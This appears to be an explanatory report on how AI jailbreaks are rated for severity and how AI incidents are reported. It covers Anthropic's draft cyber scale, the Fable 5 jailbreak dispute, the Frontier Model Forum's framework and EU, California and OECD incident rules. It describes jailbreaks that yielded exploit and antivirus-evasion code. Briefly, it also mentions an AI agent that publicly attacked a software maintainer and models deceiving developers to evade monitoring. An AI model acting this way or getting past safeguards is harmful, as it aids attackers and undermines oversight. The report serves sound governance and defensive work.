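A jailbreak that unlocks every kind of cyberattack matters far more than one that gets a single borderline answer from a model, but until 2026 developers had no agreed way to say how much more. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in which reviewers compare what a jailbroken model provides with what attackers can already get elsewhere. Ban records lack this counterfactual comparison, and so does Anthropic's risk score for banned cyber accounts.

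### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

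The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic and the administration described this finding differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, quotes Anthropic calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which there was only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Neither description shows how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker.

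When Anthropic then tested this, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon technique had only got through requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block out of caution. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more ordinary coding requests.

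These tests are good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, although Anthropic gives no success rates for the weaker models. They are weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have enabled.

Anthropic argued that without a common standard, developers didn't know which jailbreaks to fix first and governments didn't know when to step in. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and outlined four criteria on 30 June. A fuller draft followed within days.

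A scale might not have prevented the June dispute, because the two sides seem to have disagreed about the evidence as well as the severity of the jailbreak. CNAS proposes a standing government process to address disagreements about evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other developers' models before anyone judged its severity.

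### How the draft works

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gets from it, and the other two describe how soon it could lead to real attacks. The table combines the descriptions in Anthropic's draft with those in its earlier outline.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker AI models can do as much | The output is as good as a domain expert's, or speeds experts up significantly, and misuse would have severe consequences |
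| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, whereas ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. For example, a jailbreak might take a prompting expert days to reproduce yet produce work that impresses a professional hacker. Reviewers lower the score for capability gain if only a few of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to tell which ones do.

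They then add the four scores and convert the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the examples of a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which rates CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack exercise like those in common tutorials, which rates CJS-0.

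Anthropic wants each level to be several times more serious than the one below. This helps to explain why it adds the scores. Suppose each extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same factor *b*. With scores *g*, *s*, *e* and *d* on the four axes, the danger is proportional to

*b*^*g* × *b*^*s* × *b*^*e* × *b*^*d* = *b*^(*g* + *s* + *e* + *d*)

On a logarithmic scale, adding points is the same as multiplying risks. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic "in spirit", so this is an idealisation. But it shows why an extra point for discoverability can make up for one point less in capability gain, because a modest jailbreak that many people use may do as much harm as a powerful one that few people know.

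The formula can't represent a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing, because *b*^*g* never reaches zero. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule that if reviewers give a zero for capability gain, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time.

A second rule lets reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and a weakness that will take a long time to fix. Reviewers can also raise the level if the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with another that is still open. The draft doesn't specify whether they can do this for a jailbreak that stopped at zero, which might be harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

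The second rule stops a developer from arguing for a lower rating after the calculation. It offers less protection than it seems to, because a developer who wants a lower rating can set the four scores too low.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the rating depends on the date. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of programs.

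Anthropic's three related examples show how a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can do. In two of them, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical AI model in December 2021 and it finds Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at the time, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In the third, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

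With a baseline fixed in November 2021, the jailbreak would look as severe today as it did then, which makes no sense for a team deciding what to fix now. Developers' capability thresholds use fixed baselines, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, because they serve a different purpose. A CJS rating therefore can't simply replace a measurement against one of those baselines.

The moving baseline also makes ratings from different years hard to compare. Suppose a developer records ten CJS-3 jailbreaks in one year and two in the next. The drop could mean that its safeguards improved, or that rivals' models caught up and jailbreaks that unlock the same abilities now score lower. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same problem for capability thresholds, since an ability that counts as advanced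 today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

A jailbreak's score also depends on which rival models count as alternatives. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, reports that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of effort. If reviewers count a cheaply jailbroken Grok as a tool that attackers already have, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks the same abilities scores zero. One developer's weak safeguards would then lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks on other developers' models. In its draft, Anthropic refers to "widely available" models but doesn't specify whether reviewers should test them with or without their safeguards.

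A low rating doesn't mean the model is weak, either. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably get a zero for capability gain, because other models could do the same work. Yet Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. The Amazon technique didn't reach those abilities. A high score is more useful to an assessor, because it sets a lower bound on the model's ability.

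Anthropic still has no cyber threshold that such a score could inform, although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, by an outside blogger, calls cyber "the single heaviest driver of change" in the company's report.

### Rating an invented ban record

A ban record would need a lot of extra information before anyone could rate it on this scale. In an invented example, a provider closes an account on 3 August for breaking its malware rule. The record lists 23 classifier hits, of which the system blocked 19, and no appeal.

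The first difficulty is that a jailbreak produces no hit if it completely evades a classifier, so the replies that matter most could be missing from the count of 23. The four hits that the system let through might be partial successes, or they might have scored too low to block.

Suppose an investigator reads the full conversation and finds that the user got past the safeguards and the model gave him code for hiding a program from antivirus software.

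| Axis | What the ban record contains | What staff would have to add | Result in this illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | "Malware" | The model's replies, a check that the code works, and the same request tried on other tools and models, with the date | Two other public models write equally good code, so the score is 0 |
| Breadth | Nothing | Results from trying the technique on other targets and kinds of attack | It works for several kinds of attack, so the score is above 0 |
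| Ease of weaponization | 23 hits, which is not the number of tries | The number of tries and how skilled the prompting was | It worked on the second try, so the score is high |
| Discoverability | Nothing | Where the user found the technique and whether other accounts used it | It is on a public forum, so the score is the maximum |

The zero for capability gain sets the rating at CJS-0, so in practice staff would score that axis first and skip the other three. If no other model or tool could write the code, they would add all four scores, and the high scores for ease and discoverability would raise the level. The original ban record would be the same in both cases.

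Most of this work is testing, which better record-keeping can't replace. Even the technique lists that Anthropic compiled for its 832 banned cyber accounts don't show whether one jailbreak would work for everything a user attempted, or whether another company's model would have done the same tasks without a jailbreak. A provider could realistically run such tests only for the few accounts where investigators suspect a jailbreak worked.

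Enforcement teams can assess discoverability better than outside researchers, who usually can't know who else has a jailbreak they report. A provider that finds the same technique in 40 unrelated accounts within a week has good evidence that people are sharing it.

The scale rates techniques, not accounts. If ten banned users had all used the same jailbreak, they would produce ten ban records and one CJS rating. One banned user who tried three jailbreaks would produce one ban record and three ratings. A technique would get the same rating whether a student used it to show off to friends or a criminal used it to attack a hospital, because the scale's four axes don't include the user's intent or the damage done.

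A lot of serious misuse, such as the orthopoxvirus application that Claude Opus 5 drafted, involves no jailbreak. An attacker who steals the key to an account with fewer blocks may not need a jailbreak. The scale covers only cyber, and even the cyber classifiers that Anthropic described alongside it leave out ordinary fraud and scams.

### The comparison with CVSS

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10, as an example of an agreed standard from another part of security. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, explains why a similar scale for jailbreaks is attractive. The security industry accepted long ago that software will always have flaws, so it needed a common way to decide which to fix first. Jailbreaks seem to be in the same position, since Anthropic thinks it is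 probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them.

CVSS rates a software flaw such as Log4Shell, while Anthropic's CJS scale rates a jailbreak that gets a model to find such a flaw. Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the base score describes the flaw and doesn't fall as scanners improve. CJS is more useful in that respect for judging what an attacker gains.

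But twenty years of using CVSS have also shown the limits of severity scores. A high score means that a flaw could do great damage, but it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that considers more factors.

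Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work that a CVSS-based plan would require.

Like CVSS, Anthropic's four axes don't measure whether anyone is using a jailbreak. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get one. Anthropic does consider active use when it decides how fast to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems, and it promises to start work on such a case as soon as it confirms the severity.

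Several organisations collect evidence that software flaws are being exploited, but most of the equivalent evidence for jailbreaks is in the providers' own logs. Providers could use their enforcement data to estimate how likely people are to use a particular jailbreak next month, without measuring uplift. They would still have to allow for the uses they don't detect.

Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that the axes ignore where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more serious in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The criticism is correct, but Anthropic can't know what every customer has connected to its model, so customers have to do some of that assessment themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

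The rival proposal from CNAS also has four axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, covers whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign showed that jailbreaks for single exchanges and for agent tasks pose very different dangers. Anthropic's reviewers could reflect the difference under capability gain or ease of weaponization, but two reviewers might score it differently.

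### Who gives the rating

Critics worry more about who applies the scale than about its axes. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* criticizes Anthropic for trying to write rules for the whole industry. That suspicion is natural, because Anthropic wrote its draft just after losing almost three weeks of access to its newest models over a jailbreak that the draft would probably rate as informational. Techzine still agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most. A scale that ignored what other models could do would have been worse.

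In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make the broader complaint that developers grade the jailbreaks outsiders report to them, often by secret criteria, and have a reason to grade low because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. One company may have little interest in a finding that another treats as top severity. Both writers have reported jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper once sent a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

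They support Anthropic's scale because a public rubric lets outsiders check a grade. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company. They would model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988.

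For cyber, Anthropic has met part of this demand. Anyone can report a Fable 5 jailbreak through its programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, and Anthropic still decides each jailbreak's severity grade.

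Resilient Cyber would rather give the scale to an independent standards body and suggests OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, but he is still right that few people would trust a system in which software companies alone scored their own flaws. To test capability gain properly, however, an independent body would need access to the model and perhaps to the developer's logs. The government process that CNAS proposes would need the same access.

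### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a scale with wider backing, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named in June, so its membership in the forum makes the framework a step towards a common standard. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the framework's aim as a shared way to measure attempts to get round models' cybersecurity safeguards.

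The Forum's four components closely resemble Anthropic's axes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* lists them as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, each scored from 0 to 3. The baseline changes here too. A jailbroken model that can only flood a website with traffic gives attackers little, because they can already buy that service on the black market. The score rises if the model can mount a better attack than they could buy.

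The Forum gives capability gain more influence over the result by using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three factors, while another scores 3 for capability gain and 3, 2 and 2 on the others. Simple addition would rate them equally, at 10 points each, but a ceiling based on capability gain should keep the first from ranking as high. The Forum's method seems better for judging uplift, though it may understate the harm from a modest jailbreak that thousands of people use.

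The top score for capability gain also means something different on each scale. Anthropic gives its maximum of 4 for output at the level of a domain expert. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum gives its maximum of 3 when the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards, which measures how completely the safeguards failed. Two models of unequal capability could both score 3 if each did something that existing tools can't, so Anthropic's wording would be more useful for assessing capability thresholds.

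Other laboratories haven't had time to meaningfully adopt the framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Could biology have a scale like this?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work on severity to other catastrophic risks. For biology, they suggest drawing on BioTIER, SecureBio's set of prompts sorted by risk. FAR.AI already tests safeguards against chemical and biological requests as well as cyber ones, and it counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. That measure could provide a breadth score for an extended scale. *JEF Framework Expansion*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, describes a jailbreak scoring tool that already covers nerve agents, anthrax, illegal drugs and copyrighted text.

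Capability gain would be much harder to score in biology than in cyber. A cyber reviewer can give the same code to several models and see which of them finds the flaw. A biology reviewer can compare the models' answers, but can't safely test which would lead to a working weapon. The reviewer would need expert judgement or a trial with harmless stand-in tasks, and such trials are too slow for a jailbreak reported that morning.

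The moving baseline would also be riskier in biology. Finding Log4Shell is less useful to attackers today partly because defenders can detect and repair it, whereas a method for making a known pathogen still works when more AI models can explain it. If several models provided the same method, each jailbreak might score zero for capability gain even though the total danger had grown. A biology scale could avoid this by adding a fixed baseline, such as a world without generative AI. Developers could then use the moving baseline to decide which jailbreak to fix first, and the fixed one to judge whether the abilities behind it were approaching a threshold.

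## Incident severity scales in law and in international proposals

Governments already have severity criteria that cover biology as well as cyberattacks, but they wrote them to decide which incidents developers should report. The European Union, California and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, all start from harm. A developer may have to tell the authorities within days if its AI model contributes to a death, but may not have to file an incident report if the model gives a stranger expert help with a weapon and nobody gets hurt.

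### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. Developers who sign the code promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office by deadlines that depend on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
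|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough. The deadlines seem to reflect urgency more than severity, since a developer has ten days to report a death and only two to report a disrupted power grid. The code has no numbered severity levels. According to *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the code also leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives developers some leeway.

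California uses a narrower category. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
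- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

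The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Read literally, this shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so imminent danger alone doesn't create a duty to report.

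California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a counterfactual. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. This baseline resembles Google DeepMind's, which is a world without generative AI. It is stricter on developers than the moving baseline of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, because a developer can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

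Of the three, only the OECD's definitions give potential harm its own grades. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event, such as a near miss, in which it could plausibly lead to harm.

| | Harm has happened | Harm could plausibly happen |
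|---|---|---|
| Injury, disruption of infrastructure, breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Incident | Hazard |
| Death, or a serious form of the harms above | Serious incident | Serious hazard |
| Disruption that may exceed a society's capacity to cope | Disaster | Serious hazard |

The OECD's definitions let each country decide what "serious" means, and they create no duty to report and no deadlines. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned these definitions into a common form that countries can use alongside their own rules. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. According to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the mandatory criteria include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's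 connection to it.

The EU code, California law and the OECD's definitions can treat the same attack differently, even when the harm is real. One example is an espionage campaign like that of GTG-1002, the group that used Claude to break into government systems. Developers who had signed the EU code would probably have to report it within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. California probably wouldn't require developers to report it, because nobody died and people chose the overall direction of the attack. It would be an incident under the OECD's definitions, which count financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property.

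### A banned account and no victim

Capability thresholds concern potential harm, so a model can cross one before it causes any. The EU and California regulate these thresholds in the same texts as incidents, but in separate provisions. Signatories of the EU code must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. A misuse finding can therefore be covered by neither the incident rules nor the threshold rules.

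Suppose a provider bans an account after an investigator reads its conversations. The user, a science graduate, had used a jailbreak to get help making a known pathogen. Specialists judge the model's answers as good as an expert's and can't find anything similar in books or on the web. The user hadn't yet bought any materials, and nobody was harmed.

| | Incident report | Where else the finding could appear |
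|---|---|---|
| EU code | None due, because it is at most a near miss | An update to the developer's report on the model's risks |
| California | None due | A summary of risk assessments for the next model, or a complaint by an employee |
| OECD | Fits the definition of a serious hazard, but nobody has to report it | The OECD's public incident monitor, if the media cover the case |

The finding is most likely to reach a regulator under the EU code, which defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable, and update it if something materially undermines that explanation. The European Commission lists near misses as a possible reason for an update. The Commission's examples of what developers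 can collect after release also include information about breaches of a model's use restrictions, which is a form of enforcement data.

This connects bans to capability thresholds, but the developer decides whether to use the connection. If its staff conclude that one jailbroken conversation doesn't undermine their case for the model, the developer doesn't have to tell the AI Office about the account.

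In California the finding would probably go unreported. It matches the phrase "expert-level assistance" almost exactly, but that phrase is part of the definition of a catastrophic risk, which a developer has to report only once it has caused harm. The exception for deceptive models doesn't apply, because here the user deceived the model. The law does protect employees who assess these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public, so the case might still come to light, but only if an employee thinks it serious enough to report.

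The OECD would class the finding as a hazard but has no good way to learn about it. Its monitor collects incidents and hazards from media reports, so it misses a case if the provider bans the user without publicity. Anyone who reported the case on the OECD's form would have to predict the severity of the harm rather than describe it.

A different outcome changes the grade even if the model's help stays the same. Suppose the user infects himself in his laboratory and dies. The EU reporting deadline is now ten days, and the case is a serious incident by the OECD's definition. California might still not require a report, because its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people. An assessor would have learned little more about the model's abilities, except that the user could act on the advice.

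A serious incident can also have nothing to do with a capability threshold. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a common medicine and a patient dies, the developer has to report it under the EU code, although the mistake is not evidence about the model's weapons capabilities. Disinformation can be an incident under the OECD's definition, but none of OpenAI's tracked risk categories covers it.

### Testing escalation criteria on ten incidents

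Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether criteria like these would catch real incidents, assessing the rules as they stood in April 2026. They first designed their own framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response. It takes the form of a flowchart with eight criteria:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
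3. The incident is of a kind that needs an immediate response even before anyone confirms harm, such as help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge them together.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised category and reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale.
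6. Containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere.

The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" calls for sharing information or offering support, and "discard" means no international response.

The researchers then walked through ten incidents, much as security teams rehearse a cyberattack. For each, they asked whether the framework would have triggered a response, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied facts such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

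| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage campaign | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes that users made with Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| A network of websites that fed Russian disinformation into AI training data | Escalate |
| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
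| An AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot in India | Discard |
| Reported Israeli use of AI to identify military targets | Discard |
| Violent conversations that OpenAI allegedly flagged but didn't report before a school shooting | Discard |

The framework leaves out the school shooting because AI was a possible way of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. This is logical for an AI incident framework, but it excludes what may have been the most valuable enforcement record of the ten. Such a record can help prevent deaths even if the model gave the attacker no uplift.

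It discards the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If the suspects had used a chatbot, the provider might have been able to confirm that from its own records, and the result could have changed directly from "discard" to "escalate".

The hypothetical biology finding would qualify much more easily under this proposal than under the existing rules, because help with a biological weapon triggers escalation even if there are no victims. Gomez and colleagues modelled this rule on the World Health Organization's, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. But doctors can diagnose smallpox with a laboratory test, and no such test exists for "assistance" with a weapon. Anthropic's investigators couldn't establish whether the scientists in their five biology cases were working on weapons. Unless the rule sets a minimum level of uplift, developers would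 either escalate a lot of ordinary virology or each choose a different threshold.

Gomez and colleagues criticise California for requiring developers to report stolen weights only if the theft causes harm. They describe that harm as death, injury or property damage, which is the wording in the law's chapter on whistleblowers. Their criticism is stronger under the definition that governs developers' reports, which omits property damage, so a developer usually has no duty to report a theft that caused only financial losses.

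The test is less independent than the term "stress test" suggests. The researchers wrote the framework, chose the ten incidents used to test it, and judged the results themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. The study is better evidence of where the criteria become hard to apply than of how often they work.

### Harms without a definition

Many of the difficulties came from missing definitions. The Grok deepfakes peaked at about 6,700 an hour, and the researchers suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but they rate the images collectively at 4 or 5. When they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining scores across categories. These scores are hard to reconcile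 with the "escalate" results, which the researchers attribute to the severity step. They seem to have relied on their own judgement where the scale produced too low a rating.

Manipulation and psychological harm also lack a clear beginning and end. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule designed for single events would either never apply here or apply permanently.

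Gomez and colleagues propose copying banks, which record fraud losses continuously and escalate only when the losses exceed a set limit. The trigger for AI would be an unusual change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. This is sensible, but a developer would also have to report changes to its detection systems, since a better classifier alone could trigger escalation.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) adds loss of control to the poorly defined domains. The agent that attacked the software maintainer is a good example. Nobody identified its operator or the model it ran on, so it is hard to tell whose control failed.

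### Evidence that no single company holds

Even good definitions wouldn't help if nobody had the facts to apply them. The developer may see a model give dangerous advice but not what the user does next, while police or hospitals may see the harm but not the conversation. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and consider it a reason for mandatory reporting, because the company that sees the early signs has the least incentive to disclose them.

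The evidence can also be spread across several developers. If one person asks three companies' models for help with three stages of an attack, each company might see only a minor violation. Gomez and Machado want developers to recognise such patterns by adopting shared definitions, compatible record formats and data-sharing agreements. The stress-test paper recommends starting with standard harm categories, because OpenAI's mental-health indicators and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but don't measure the same thing. Continuous monitoring and agreed limits would follow.

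This shared schema would make incidents easier to combine, but it would leave out most of what a threshold assessor needs. The criterion closest to uplift is the first, which is whether AI caused the harm. The researchers considered 27 possible dimensions and rejected the actor's intent because assessors can rarely determine it in time, which is a good reason in an emergency. None of the 27 covers the user's skill or the quality of the model's answer, although both can matter more to a capability assessment than the number of countries affected.

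Some evidence lies outside AI companies. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in the test, and the researchers conclude that even perfect sharing between developers wouldn't have revealed them. However, OpenAI has found several other influence operations in its own records.

Developers already have one channel for sharing evidence. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, such as flaws that let users get past safeguards; threats to AI systems or from their misuse; and capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. The invented biology finding could fit all three categories, because it involves a jailbreak, a suspicious user and a model that gave expert-level answers. Little is publicly known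 about how often the companies use the agreement, or whether a shared finding has ever changed a model's risk rating. Because the agreement is between companies, it doesn't replace reports to a government.

### Objections to a common schema

A detailed record of a dangerous conversation is itself dangerous, and it may contain trade secrets or expose an innocent user. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, in annual reports starting in 2027. The EU code likewise preserves legal duties of confidentiality. These protections address much of the objection to reporting incidents to a government, but they also prevent other developers, who might be facing the same user, from learning from the reports. A shared schema could address this by including two versions of each record, a full one for the regulator and a shorter one for other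 companies that describes the method of misuse but omits the user's identity and the model's answers.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A developer that writes down "our model gave this user expert-level help" has created evidence for anyone who later sues it. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice, but compares it with EU data breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. Air accident investigators also examine near misses without assigning blame.

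Developers have the least incentive to report findings where nobody was harmed. A large developer that hides a critical safety incident in California risks a penalty of up to $1 million, but it risks no such penalty for keeping quiet about the invented biology case, and a written report might hurt it in court. A voluntary channel with legal protection or anonymous reporting might bring in more of these cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine such choices, including near-miss reporting and the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

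The remaining objection is that a common scale would make unlike harms look comparable. Gomez and colleagues concede that giving numbers to deaths, distress and damage to democracy involves value judgements, and that easily counted harms will get more attention. Numbers work better when they measure something concrete. For example, the thresholds in the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses.

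Uplift has no such unit. If OpenAI and Google both reported "level 3 uplift", they might be measuring against different baselines. This is a problem for a common score, but companies can share a record format without one, as they already do when they use MITRE's catalogue to describe cyberattacks. For the invented biology case, the company could record in separate fields that the user had a science degree, that specialists rated the answers as expert-level, that they found nothing similar in books or on the web, and that no harm was known. A regulator could then compare the case with another company's without first agreeing on a score for either.
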